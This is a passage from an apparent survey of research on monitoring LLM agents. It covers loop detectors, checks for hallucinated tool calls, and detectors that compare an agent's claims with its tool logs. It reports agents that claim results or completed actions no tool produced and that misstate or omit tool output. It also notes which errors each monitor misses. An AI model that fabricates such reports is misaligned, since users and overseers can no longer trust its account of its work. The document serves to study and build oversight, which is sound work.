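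The same sequence of actions can also come from a stuck agent or a thorough one. In two invented runs, a coding agent edits a program and then runs its tests, repeating this cycle four times. In the first run, the number of failing tests falls from 12 to 7, then 3, then 0, while in the second, the same import error appears every time. Both sequences are edit → execute repeated four times, so only the test results distinguish the two runs.

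Gharzeddine and Saab (2026), in *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, compared an agent that could return to any earlier subtask with one that could only retry the current subtask or move forward, mostly using GPT-4o mini. Going back raised the success rate in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent has to search for objects it can't see and may look in the wrong place. In TextCraft, a game of making items from a mostly known chain of ingredients, going back often added cost without improving results.

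Retries after an error are no clearer a signal. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that agents retry the same failed tool after about 47% of errors, whether or not the run succeeds. Detours are also common in successful runs. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, found a loop or a departure from the expected path in 663 of 1,294 successful runs, or 51%.

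### Long runs and hard tasks

Studies of coding agents regularly find that failed runs are longer than successful ones. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), failed SWE-agent runs were 12.6% longer on one set of bugs and 18.5% on another. For OpenHands, another coding agent, the differences were 31.0% and 82.5%.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that failed runs were longer than successful ones for each of 19 coding agents, by 14% to 112%. It then compared runs on the same task, using 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. On 263 of these tasks (63%), the successful runs were longer.

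The two results are compatible because hard tasks take more steps and also fail more often. If an agent takes about 60 steps on a hard bug and usually fails, but takes 20 on an easy one and usually succeeds, its failed runs will be longer on average even if the number of steps doesn't affect its chance of fixing either bug. Comparing runs on the same task removes this effect, but those runs come from different agents, so the result may partly reflect better agents working for longer. It doesn't show that a given agent would succeed more often if it took more steps.

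### A live monitor that flags almost every run

Cho and colleagues also simulated a monitor that watches SWE-agent step by step. After a warm-up period, it raises an alarm when the cycle rate and the number of different states cross simple limits, or when the agent stays in one state for at least five steps. It caught 95.5% of the failing runs, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct, giving an F1 score of 0.904. On average, it raised the alarm 32% of the way through a run.

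Flagging every run would score higher than the monitor, at 0.914, because 84.3% of the runs fail. The reported percentages imply that, out of 1,000 such runs, the monitor would flag about 805 of the 843 failures and 132 of the 157 successes. Stopping every flagged run would leave only about 25 successful runs. The paper counts 68% of the computation as saved, but some of that saving would come from ending runs that would have succeeded.

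AUROC, which shows how well the features rank failed runs above successful ones, is a fairer measure than F1. At the 25% checkpoint, the one closest to when the monitor usually raises an alarm, the features had an AUROC of about 0.66. That is better than guessing but far too weak to justify stopping most runs.

The cycle rate appears to be the share of steps that repeat an earlier action type. If so, it depends heavily on the length of the run. One group of failed SWE-agent runs averaged 99 steps and had a cycle rate of 0.924, while another averaged 29 steps and had a rate of 0.755. Runs of those lengths that used seven action types would have almost the same rates (0.93 and 0.76). A run with seven action types would exceed the monitor's limit of 0.778 at step 32 regardless of what the agent was doing, so the rule works much like a step limit.

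A stricter limit of 0.957 produced no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of the failures. This limit could be useful for ending hopeless runs automatically if the result holds on new data. With seven action types, it would take effect at step 163.

The monitor did somewhat better than flagging runs at random on the airline tasks, where 76% of its alarms were correct and about 60% of runs failed. Its alarms were slightly less accurate than random flagging on the retail tasks and no better than random on SWE-smith.

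### Rules that also read the content

Developers often use simpler rules that compare the agent's tool calls. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one. Before each call, the software combines the tool's name and arguments into a short code, or fingerprint. If the same fingerprint appears three times in the last 20 calls, the software skips the call and tells the agent to try something else. The developers added the rule after agents kept trying to read files that did not exist. Earlier limits counted any repeated use of a tool, even with different arguments, and reacted much later.

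Identical calls can still be legitimate, because an agent may rerun the same test command after each fix. A rule also has to check what happened between the calls to count this as progress.

*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) introduces ToolPulse, a monitor that uses more of this context. The researchers tested it on SWE-agent, where it reads each proposed call and its result. The table shows alarms from four of its rules across 1,080 runs. For three of these rules, another language model, Kimi-K3, judged from the surrounding steps whether each alarm was justified.

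| Pattern | When the rule fires | Alarms | Judged justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated call | The agent proposes the same tool and arguments three times in a row | 164 | Not judged |
| Repeated error | The same tool fails with the same error, and the agent has changed nothing in between | 154 | 71% |
| Repeated cycle | A sequence of functions, such as reading, editing and testing, occurs three times in a row | 48 | 60% |
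| Similar stretches | Three neighbouring parts of the run resemble each other in tools, arguments, text length, timing and errors | 1,841 | 62% |

The rule for repeated errors had the highest share of justified alarms. It uses the error itself and checks whether the agent has tried to fix anything, information that a string of action types lacks. In a pilot study, Yang and colleagues tried a detector that read only tool names. It flagged only three loops in 30 unassisted runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and they concluded that tool names can't distinguish sensible iteration from an unproductive loop. A detector based on similar stretches flagged 36 in the same runs, but the larger test shows that many such alarms are false.

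A language model can also judge repetition directly. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) turns each step into a record of its purpose, reasoning, action and result, and has a model look for steps that the agent repeats without justification. This method could distinguish the two test-and-edit runs above, but it depends on the model's judgment.

### Whether warnings help

When a ToolPulse rule fires, the software adds a message to what the agent reads next. Yang and colleagues compared four kinds of message with no message. The first only describes the repeated behaviour, the second adds a fixed suggestion, the third presents the reminder and the tool result as structured data, and the fourth contains advice that another model writes for the situation. Three models each attempted 90 bug fixes in Python, C++ and Java, once under each condition.

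| Condition | Bugs fixed, out of 270 attempts |
|---|---|
| No warning | 101 |
| Simple reminder | 105 |
| Reminder with fixed suggestion | 104 |
| Structured reminder | 99 |
| Advice from a second model | 103 |

The warnings had almost no overall effect. With the simple reminder, agents fixed 15 bugs they had not fixed without it, but failed on 11 they had fixed before. A difference that small could easily be chance.

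The agents often changed what they were doing after a warning. The judge found a real correction after 62% of justified alarms for similar stretches and 91% of those for repeated errors. These figures weren't compared with unassisted runs, so they don't show how many of the changes the warnings caused. In the pilot, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made an exact repeat of a call three times without being warned, and moved on by itself each time. After 80 of the 164 alarms for repeated calls, the agent stopped at once, but in 60 of those 80 cases it repeated a call again later in the task.

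Reminding an agent that it is repeating itself can stop it from rerunning a failing test, but doesn't help it find the cause of the failure.

A warning can also interrupt a sensible response. In one pilot task, a testing package was missing. The agent installed it when there were no warnings, but with warnings it first tried to write code to get around the problem and installed the package only after more failures. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes software that adds guidance to failed tool results. Its developers chose to miss some failures rather than risk false alarms, so the software looks for explicit error flags and known error formats, and ignores error words in the middle of an otherwise normal result.

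### An ordinary run built on a false fact

A correct refund would produce the same sequence of actions as the refund run with the misread date, so any score based only on the order of actions must be the same for both. The other features would hardly help, because the messages would be about the same length and neither run would trigger an error. More training data wouldn't help either, because the classifier doesn't receive the misread date.

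Failed runs that look normal were also common on SWE-agent. Cho and colleagues sorted 1,666 failed runs into two groups by their features. In one group, with 44% of the runs, the runs were long and the agent seemed stuck, often while editing. The other 56% were short, averaging 29 steps, and 98.7% of these reached the submit step, which was the strongest sign of success in a separate analysis. In these runs, the agent searched, edited and submitted in a normal order, but its patch was wrong, and detecting that requires running the right tests on the code.

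## Catching invented tool calls before they run

Software can test each tool call before it runs, which matters most for actions the agent can't undo, such as refunds. These tests can catch errors that the order of the agent's actions doesn't reveal. The easiest to find are hallucinated tool calls, which rely on a tool, argument, file or other state that doesn't exist.

### The registry check

An agent's harness has a registry, which lists the available tools and the arguments that each one accepts. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, describes a check that needs only this registry:

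1. Is the tool in the registry?
2. Does the tool declare every argument in the call?
3. Does the call include every required argument?
4. Does each value have the declared type and fall within any allowed range or list?

If any answer is no, the software rejects the call. Suppose the shop's refund tool requires an order number, an amount and a reason code from a fixed list, and the customer's order is number 1024.

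| Proposed call | Result |
|---|---|
| Waive the deadline for order 1024 | Rejected: no such tool |
| Refund order 1024, $80, valid reason, "override: yes" | Rejected: the tool declares no "override" argument |
| Refund order 1024, "all of it", valid reason | Rejected: the amount is not a number |
| Refund order 1042, $80, valid reason | Allowed, although it is the wrong order |
| Refund order 1024, $80, valid reason, 42 days after delivery | Allowed, although the refund window has closed |

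The last row is the call from the refund run. Its form is perfect, so no check of names and types could stop it.

Iyer tried to provoke bad calls from ten models, using 60 adversarial prompts per model in each of two setups. In the restricted setup, the provider's interface steered the model towards the listed tools and arguments. In the free-text setup, the model wrote its call as ordinary text for a program to parse. The models named a nonexistent tool 3 times in the restricted setup and 34 times in the free-text setup. Larger models were not reliably better. Llama 3.1 produced bad calls in 55% of free-text attempts at 8 billion parameters and 57% at 70 billion. Claude Opus 4.8 produced no bad calls in the restricted setup, but it made no call at all in 70% of those attempts.

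The registry check rejects all 322 bad calls that Iyer counted. This is true almost by definition, because the same registry was used to identify the bad calls.

Invented tool names seem to be much rarer without such prompts. Akash and Gupta found none in 2,599 calls by five Anthropic models (*Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent and Intra-Family Non-Monotonic on BFCL Multi-Turn*). In the open Qwen3 family, the rate was highest for the 14B model, at 1.87% of calls. When software answered each unknown name with a "tool not found" message and let the model retry once, invented tools fell from 14 in 973 calls to zero in 945.

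Checks miss some calls that mix up two real tools. In a scripted test, Iyer gave one tool the arguments meant for another, and 61 of 400 such calls passed because the arguments happened to fit. Tool names can also be ambiguous when an agent uses tools from several suppliers. If a trusted server and an unknown one both offer "delete_file", the call has to specify the server as well as the tool.

### Hallucinated calls in coding agents

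A registry doesn't record whether a file exists or what a software package contains. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) studied this wider class of error in coding agents. They started with 80,036 public SWE-agent runs released in 2024 and kept at most one failed and one successful run per reported bug. This left 3,560 failed runs and 838 successful ones.

They then collected suspicious calls, using fixed rules to pick out commands that had failed during execution and the harness's messages to identify editor commands it had rejected. Two researchers compared each candidate with the files as they stood just before the call, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 9,595 hallucinated calls out of 120,801, or 8%.

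At least one hallucinated call occurred in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the successful ones. Part of this gap is probably due to length, since failed runs averaged 30 calls and successful runs 16. The rates per call were closer, at 8.2% in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones.

| False assumption | Share of hallucinated calls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A file or folder is at a certain path | 43.3% | The agent opens a file that is in another folder |
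| A Python module or function exists | 41.9% | The agent imports a function that the package doesn't contain |
| The tool accepts these arguments, or the editor is in the right state | 14.7% | The agent gives a line number where the tool expects a file name |
| A suitable software version is installed | 0.04% | The agent runs code that needs a different version |

Shan and colleagues tracked whether and how quickly agents recovered in 1,606 episodes that began with a failed command and an identifiable missing item. In 1,120 of them, the agent eventually ran a corrected version of the command, after a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens. In the other 486 (30.3%), the agent never did, and it continued for a median of 18 more steps before failing the task. The hallucinated call did not necessarily cause these failures, because an agent may drop a command when it changes its approach.

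Every candidate in this study came from an execution failure or a harness rejection, so the count largely excludes silent errors. By this definition, neither the refund agent nor an agent that edits the wrong existing file makes a hallucinated call. The 46.6% is therefore the share of failed runs that contained a mistake the environment had already reported, and it gives little information about how often those runs contained silent errors.

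### How StateMirror checks a call

StateMirror, the detector that Shan and colleagues built from these findings, sits between the agent and the environment. It treats a proposed call a as a set of assumptions, φ(a), and tests each assumption p against the current state s of the files and tools:

H(a, s) = { p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false }

Here ψ(p, s) is the result of the test, and H is the set of assumptions that turn out to be false. If H is not empty, StateMirror reports a hallucinated call. It works in four stages.

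1. It converts the call to a standard form that includes the command, its arguments and the current folder. If the command runs a Python script, StateMirror also reads the script.
2. It extracts the assumptions. The line `from dvc import DVC` assumes that Python can find a package named dvc and that this package provides something named DVC.
3. It tests each assumption without running the command or changing any files. In this case, it finds the package but no DVC inside it.
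4. It returns a warning that names the false assumption, so the agent can correct the line before it causes an error.

The assumptions depend on the action. Reading a file requires the file to exist, while creating one requires only the folder. If the script computes a file name as it runs, StateMirror can't determine the name in advance and skips that assumption. It also lets a call through when a test is inconclusive. These choices keep false alarms low but cause StateMirror to miss some errors.

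Shan and colleagues tested it on 2,508 actions from failed runs of four coding agents. Annotators had confirmed that 1,401 of these were hallucinated and decided that the other 1,107 were not. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of hallucinated actions caught. The last row is a simple baseline calculated from the same counts.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Median time |
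|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 0.940 | 0.722 | 0.817 | 1.5 milliseconds |
| Qwen3.7 Plus as judge | 0.694 | 0.535 | 0.604 | 17.7 seconds |
| Codex 5.6 Sol as judge | 0.640 | 0.542 | 0.587 | 14.5 seconds |
| Kimi K3 as judge | 0.771 | 0.445 | 0.565 | 16.8 seconds |
| Flag every action | 0.559 | 1 | 0.717 | None |

All three language models had a lower F1 than flagging everything. They were at a disadvantage because they received a description of the project and earlier edits but could not inspect the files. StateMirror is ordinary software, so it uses no tokens. It is usually fast, although 5% of its checks took more than 0.3 seconds.

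More than half of the test actions were hallucinated, which makes high precision easier to achieve than in normal use. In a live test, which is better evidence, StateMirror checked 3,829 actions across 385 tasks and issued 50 warnings. It didn't block any actions, and 46 of the 50 it flagged failed immediately.

For 288 of the 390 hallucinated calls that StateMirror missed in the main test, it had not extracted the relevant code or command, or had not reconstructed a file. Recall was only 0.532 on calls from successful runs, where more of the errors depended on values or temporary files that exist only while a program runs. Following imports two levels deeper into the project's code caught just 8 more hallucinated calls and added 11 false alarms.

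### Time saved, but no more bugs fixed

Agents can usually act on these warnings. In a controlled test, they corrected 95 of 100 hallucinated calls before running them.

The researchers measured the effect on whole tasks using 79 SWE-agent runs with Qwen3.8 in which StateMirror had logged a warning without blocking the call. They replayed each run up to that call, blocked it and let the agent continue. Average time fell from 739 to 623 seconds, and average token use from 805,000 to 710,000. The agents fixed 48 of the 79 bugs both with and without blocking. StateMirror raised a relevant warning in only 79 of 475 runs, so the reduction averages about 16,000 tokens per run across all 475.

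The unchanged success rate fits the hand-labelled failures described at the start, where invalid calls almost never ruined a run. Coding agents usually work in an isolated copy of a project, so a failed command does little damage, and its error message contains much the same information as StateMirror's warning. An early check is more valuable when a command can do harm before it fails, as with a script that deletes old customer records and then tries to open a missing file.

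### Reading the model's activations

Neither kind of check can catch a call that uses order number 1042 when that order exists but belongs to someone else. A detector that uses the model's internal computations might catch this error, if those computations differ between right and wrong calls.

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues tested this idea in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (January 2026). Their method scores a single tool call, whereas the earlier section described how activations can help predict the outcome of a whole run. It takes activations from the language model's last layer at the start of the tool name, their average over the arguments, and the activations at the closing bracket. A small neural network then uses these to estimate the chance that the call is wrong. They tested the method on calculator, finance, health, sustainability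 and shopping tasks, and counted a call as wrong if its tool or arguments differed from the reference answer.

| Model | Wrong calls caught | Alarms that were correct | Accuracy | Accuracy with no alarms at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 86% | 86% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 71% | 73% | 57% |
| Qwen-7B | 62% | 34% | 74% | 83% |

The detector missed roughly 40% or more of the wrong calls. With Qwen-7B, it was less accurate than a detector that never flagged a call.

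Healy and colleagues also generated each call three times and measured how well the versions agreed. This simpler method was 94% to 95% accurate and raised almost no false alarms, but it requires extra computation. Its comparison with the activation-based method may not be fair, because the published scores for Llama imply that about 24% of the calls in the agreement test were wrong, compared with 43% in the activation test.

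### Token probability and repeated samples

The later study *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* (Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, found that agreement between five samples was close to guessing, and so was token probability. Both had an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of only 0.51 to 0.62. The study covered seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

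As with the misread date, a model that makes the same mistake every time agrees with itself, so the extra samples add only cost.

The detailed results cover only five of the seven models and vary more widely than the headline range. For two Llama models and Qwen-2.5-3B, every AUC was between 0.505 and 0.615. For Gemma 4 2B, agreement had an AUC of 0.180, meaning that the samples usually agreed more on wrong calls than on correct ones. Token probability also ranked calls backwards for Phi-4, with an AUC of 0.346. An operator would need labelled calls to discover these reversals, as with the reversed confidence scores on τ²-bench.

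The two studies drew their tasks from the same dataset and share three authors. The later one does not explain why agreement did so much worse.

### Attention as a graph

Noël and colleagues compared an extended version of the activation detector with two detectors that use attention weights, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones. The attention detectors treat the tokens as points in a graph and the weights as links between them. A low Fiedler value (λ₂) means the graph is close to splitting into separate groups, which the researchers associate with wrong calls.

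For two tokens joined by a link of weight w, the calculation starts from a matrix called the Laplacian:

L = [ w  −w ; −w  w ]

Its eigenvalues are 0 and 2w, so λ₂, the second smallest, is 2w. As the link weakens, λ₂ falls towards zero. The same calculation works for hundreds of tokens.

The detectors compute λ₂ and four related measures at every layer of the model. The layer-by-layer version gives all these numbers to a set of decision trees, which can learn that a low value at one particular layer is a bad sign. The summary version first reduces each measure to statistics such as its average and its slope across the layers. These are the AUC values:

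| Model | Activations | Attention, layer by layer | Attention, summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.856 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.967 | 0.918 | 0.894 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.896 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.905 |
| Phi-4 Mini, 3.8B | 0.969 | 0.924 | 0.432 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.848 | 0.870 | 0.888 |
| Phi-4, 14B | 0.882 | 0.917 | 0.907 |

For every model, the best detector did far better than token probability. Combining activations with attention did not reliably improve on the better of the two alone.

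### Whether the best detector depends on model size

Noël and colleagues recommend choosing the detector by model size. They suggest the layer-by-layer detector for models with up to 3 billion parameters or at least 14 billion, and the summary detector for models with 8 billion. Their table doesn't fit this rule well, because activations did best for three of the four models with up to 3 billion parameters.

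The differences are also small for tests of this size. Each test set had only about 110 to 150 calls, and for every model the confidence intervals of the best and second-best detectors overlapped.

The researchers ran a second test with only Llama models, to separate the effect of size from other differences between model families. Activations did best at all three sizes:

| Model | Activations | Attention, layer by layer | Attention, summary |
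|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.886 | 0.570 | 0.552 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.919 | 0.665 | 0.612 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.916 | 0.839 | 0.719 |

This test put the attention detectors at a disadvantage by giving them data from only eight layers. The results suggest that these detectors improve with model size, but not that an operator should switch methods at 8 billion parameters. The activation detector's score on the 8B model rose from 0.848 in the first test to 0.916 in the second, which the researchers attribute to the smaller sample. That change is larger than the 0.040 lead behind the recommendation for 8B models.

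A model's design may matter more than its size. The summary detector failed on Phi-4 Mini, which Noël and colleagues attribute to a form of attention in which several parts of the model share calculations. But the Llama models use the same general design, and the detector worked on them in the first test, so this can't be the whole explanation.

These detectors also need a sensible alarm threshold. Noël's earlier paper, *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026), reports that a single attention measure caught 213 of 217 wrong calls by Llama 3.1 8B, or 98.2%. Only 23.6% of its alarms were correct, which means it flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls. If it had flagged all 1,000, 21.7% of its alarms would have been correct. The measure's AUC was 0.541, and its threshold does not carry over to other models.

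### Arguments the customer never gave

An agent may also guess a tool argument that the request leaves out. If a customer asks for a flight to Sydney without giving a date, the agent may pick a date and book the flight. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) counts a guessed argument as hallucinated even if it turns out to be right.

The Latent Critic detects invented tool calls using a small trained addition to the agent's model. The addition processes the call as the model writes it, without changing it, then produces a short verdict such as "ungrounded: date". In tests with Qwen3-4B, the detector's confidence that an argument was unsupported rose from 16% after the tool name to 95% once the model had written the argument's name.

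With Qwen3-4B, the Latent Critic had an AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.915 for a separate trained judge, 0.782 for a simple activation probe and 0.674 for token entropy. On a different collection of tools, the Latent Critic scored 0.925, while the probe fell to 0.616 and entropy to 0.485. With a Llama-based model, the same change of tools lowered the Latent Critic's score from 0.926 to 0.649.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh then let the detector block calls. Agents recovered from 37% of blocks when the message identified the unsupported argument, and from 24% when they were told only that the call was hallucinated. The specific message also reduced the share of good calls blocked from 9.4% to 2.9%. On the different tools, however, the detector blocked 13.2% of good calls even with the specific message.

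A shop would probably set a stricter threshold. With Qwen3-4B, the Latent Critic caught 38.7% of unsupported arguments at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 50 of 1,000 proposed refunds contained such an argument and these rates held, the critic would stop about 19 of them and miss about 31, and it would also stop about 10 good refunds.

### What each check can stop

When an action can't be undone, it matters most which errors a check can find before the tool call runs.

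| Error in the proposed call | Registry and types | Test against the environment | Detector that reads the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool does not exist | Yes | Yes, if it includes the registry | Sometimes |
| An argument has the wrong name or type | Yes | Yes, if it includes the tool's rules | Sometimes |
| A file or function does not exist | No | Usually | Not tested here |
| The agent guessed a value that the customer never gave | Only if the value has an invalid form | Only if the value refers to something that doesn't exist | Sometimes |
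| The agent chose the wrong existing order | No | Only with a rule that links the order to the customer | Sometimes |
| The agent misread the delivery date | No | Only with a rule that checks the refund window | Not tested here |

The registry check takes almost no compute, so there is little reason to leave it out. Detectors that read the model's internal activations need the same access to them as the activation probe for whole runs. Because these detectors raise false alarms, they are better suited to sending a refund to a person for review than to rejecting it.

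A developer could add the date check suggested at the start by giving StateMirror the assumption that delivery took place no more than 30 days before the refund. StateMirror can't derive such a rule from the call alone, so someone has to write one for each policy that matters.

Registry and environment checks also inspect only the calls an agent makes, so they cannot catch an agent that reports a tool's result without calling the tool.

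## Checking what the agent says against what its tools returned

A detector can catch false reports by comparing the agent's statements with the log of the run. If the agent quotes a price, the log should contain a tool result with that price. The comparison needs only text, so it works with commercial models that don't expose token probabilities. The comparison is simple when the log contains no tool result, but much harder when the agent has drawn its conclusions from dozens of searches.

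### Results that no tool returned

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) counts a run as fabricated tool use if no tool returned any output and the final answer still asserts a result or a completed action that would have required a tool. Refusals, empty answers, unfilled placeholders and statements of intent don't count. The rule doesn't cover runs in which any tool returned output, so it misses an agent that looks up an order and then announces a refund it never issued.

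Gurram used simulated tools to test 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on tasks such as checking the weather, adding calendar events and booking medical appointments.

| Model | Runs without a tool call | Fabricated, by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 126 of 200 | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 190 of 200 | 38.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81 of 200 | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 of 50 | 18.0% |
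| Qwen2.5-14B | 78 of 200 | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 120 of 200 | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30 of 200 | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28 of 200 | 10.5% |
| o3-mini | 6 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60 of 200 | 6.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 2 of 200 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 of 200 | 0% |

Two models can have similar rates of invented results for different reasons. GPT-4o mini had 120 runs in which it ran no tool, but a judge model found an invented result in only 29 of them. GPT-4.1 mini had 30 such runs, and the judge found an invented result in 28.

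Much of the problem came from the harness. The nine proprietary models produced 469 runs in which no tool call was executed, and in 462 of these the model had written a call and a final answer in the same output. The harness accepted the final answer and ended the run before executing the call, so the user received the model's guess at what the tool would return. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with its native tool-call format. The rates in the table therefore depend on both the model and the harness. A developer could probably prevent many fabrications by stopping the model's output after each call.

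The validation is provisional because nobody has labelled these runs by hand yet. On the 734 runs without a call, the judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, agreed with 96% of the rule's alarms, but the rule found only 66% of the runs that the judge labelled as fabricated, so the percentages in the table are probably too low. The rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash is 65.5% by the judge's labels. For the four open-weight models, only the final answers and step counts remain, so nobody can recheck their rates against full logs.

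Gurram also had four OpenAI models attempt the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. The models gave a confident answer without a successful tool call in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones. The study had set a margin of 10 percentage points for treating the two conditions as equivalent, and the pooled result met that standard. But 10 points is a wide margin for a rate of about 14%, and GPT-4.1 alone did not meet the standard. It fabricated answers 8.8 points less often with real tools. These tasks also differed from those in the main test.

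### Contradicting, adding and omitting

A program can search a tool's results for every number in the agent's answer. Gurram tried such a rule on 600 tasks with GPT-4o mini. It withheld 62 answers, but only 24% of them were wrong, compared with 56% of the answers in a run without the monitor. The rule withheld correct answers partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as claims. These percentages are rough because a crude text match decided which answers were wrong. The rule also can't detect missing facts.

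*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) provides 48,741 examples for training and testing detectors that read the whole answer. Each example contains a user's request, the tool results and an answer that is either correct or has one main type of error. The table gives F1 scores on the 11,606 test examples. Its illustrations are invented and use a lookup tool that returns a price of $80 and a return fee of $6. RAGTruth is an older set of errors in answers based on retrieved documents.

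| Error | Illustration | GPT-5.4 mini, prompted | Kimi 2.6, prompted | Qwen3.5-2B, trained on RAGTruth | Qwen3.5-2B, trained on ToolHACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the result | "The price was $90" | 0.547 | 0.558 | 0.705 | 0.928 |
| Adds to the result | "The kettle has a two-year guarantee" | 0.679 | 0.708 | 0.780 | 0.964 |
| Omits something the user needs | The answer leaves out the return fee | 0.378 | 0.581 | 0.127 | 0.933 |
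| Offers an action that no tool can perform | "Shall I book a courier?" | 0.592 | 0.596 | 0.567 | 0.948 |

An omission leaves no false text to find, so the detector has to work out what the user needed and then notice that it is missing. Training on RAGTruth hardly helped with this, even though the trained detector beat both prompted models on contradictions and additions.

The detector trained on ToolHACE did best on every type, but its training and test examples came from the same process. Ivanov and colleagues made many of them by editing the tool result and leaving the answer alone, so that a previously correct answer contradicted the result or was no longer supported by it. Such editing can leave clues. In an early version, 99% of the examples with an unavailable action ended with a phrase beginning "Would you like", and a detector could recognise two other types of error by the answer's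 length. The researchers corrected both flaws, though smaller ones may remain.

Locating the exact words that were wrong was also harder than detecting that an answer contained an error. For contradictions, the best detector's F1 fell from 0.928 when judging the whole answer to 0.718 when locating the wrong passage.

Contradictions were the least common type of error in unedited answers from small open models. Among 2,155 of these answers that judge models labelled as faulty, 33% omitted something, 30% added something, 23% offered an unavailable action and 14% contradicted the tool's output. A checker that only looks for conflicting values would miss most of these errors.

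### Following a claim through many searches

ToolHACE tests one answer at a time, but a research agent may draw a conclusion after its third search and rely on it in the next twenty without rechecking the evidence. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DRIFT, a method for tracing such conclusions through a finished run. DRIFT divides the run into segments, each covering one local goal such as a search or a comparison. A language model then audits the segments in four stages.

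1. The model lists the few claims that could change the answer. Each entry in this ledger has the form c = (a, i, b, U, τ, σ), where a is the claim, i is the segment that introduces it, b is the first segment where it affects later work, U is the set of later segments that use it, τ is its type, and σ is its status, from exploratory to final.
2. The model searches the run for evidence and labels the support for each claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting.
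3. Separate prompts examine the doubtful claims for particular problems, such as the wrong person, an ignored condition or a faulty calculation.
4. The model traces each remaining bad claim through the run and marks the segments that commit to it, reuse it or put it in the answer.

One test question asks for the total points in a snooker match, and its clues include the year the loser turned professional. In segment 1, the agent settles on the 2021 UK Championship final without checking all the clues. In segment 7, it uses the year Zhao Xintong turned professional to satisfy the clue about the loser, although Zhao won that match. The ledger for this run would contain the claim that the 2021 final is the right match, and the support check would label that claim conflicting. With Claude or DeepSeek as the auditor, DRIFT marked segments 1, 3, 7 and 8, the same segments the human annotators had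 marked. Most simpler prompts found only the contradiction in segment 7.

DRIFT counts an unsupported idea as an error only when the agent treats it as settled. An agent may search for a candidate because it has no evidence yet, and a failed search does no harm if the agent drops the idea.

### The TELBench results

Wang and colleagues collected 2,790 runs by giving 465 research questions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each in two agent frameworks. Two language models flagged possible errors in every run, and two human experts from a team of seven checked, corrected or added to them. Each expert spent more than 300 hours on the work.

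The experts found at least one error in 1,890 runs (67.7%), including 97.3% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer and 36.9% of those that ended in a right one. Errors were rare in search segments (2.9%) but common where the agent chose between candidates (60.5%) or wrote its final answer (51.8%). Part of this difference comes from how an error was defined, because the agent rarely commits to anything when it searches.

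The researchers selected 1,000 of the runs with errors, 600 easy and 400 hard, for a benchmark called TELBench. The runs have an average of 12 segments each. An auditor receives the question and the segments and must list the segments with errors. "Simple prompt" in the next table means the model read the run once and answered directly. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the auditor identified the earliest marked error.

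| Auditing model | F1, simple prompt | F1, Claude Code | F1, DRIFT | First-error accuracy, simple prompt | First-error accuracy, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.225 | 0.202 | 0.505 | 10.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.339 | 0.377 | 0.525 | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.219 | 0.298 | 0.549 | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.310 | 0.290 | 0.484 | 15.7% | 19.9% |

DRIFT had the highest F1 with every model. Claude Code, a general coding agent, did not reliably beat the simple prompt, so DRIFT's extra structure seems to matter more than using an agent. When the researchers added DRIFT's stages one at a time, the ledger of claims brought the largest gain.

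The paper's summary reports gains of up to 30 percentage points in both finding errors and identifying the first one. The table supports this only for finding errors, where F1 rose by 33 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. First-error accuracy rose by at most 13.4 points, and the best auditor missed the first error in three out of four runs.

The F1 scores of the simple prompts are also a weak baseline. In the full collection, 17.4% of the segments in failed runs were errors. If the test runs had the same share, an auditor that marked every segment would score an F1 of about 0.30, which is higher than the scores of two of the four simple prompts. Those prompts also asked for a sparse list of errors, which may have led the models to report too few.

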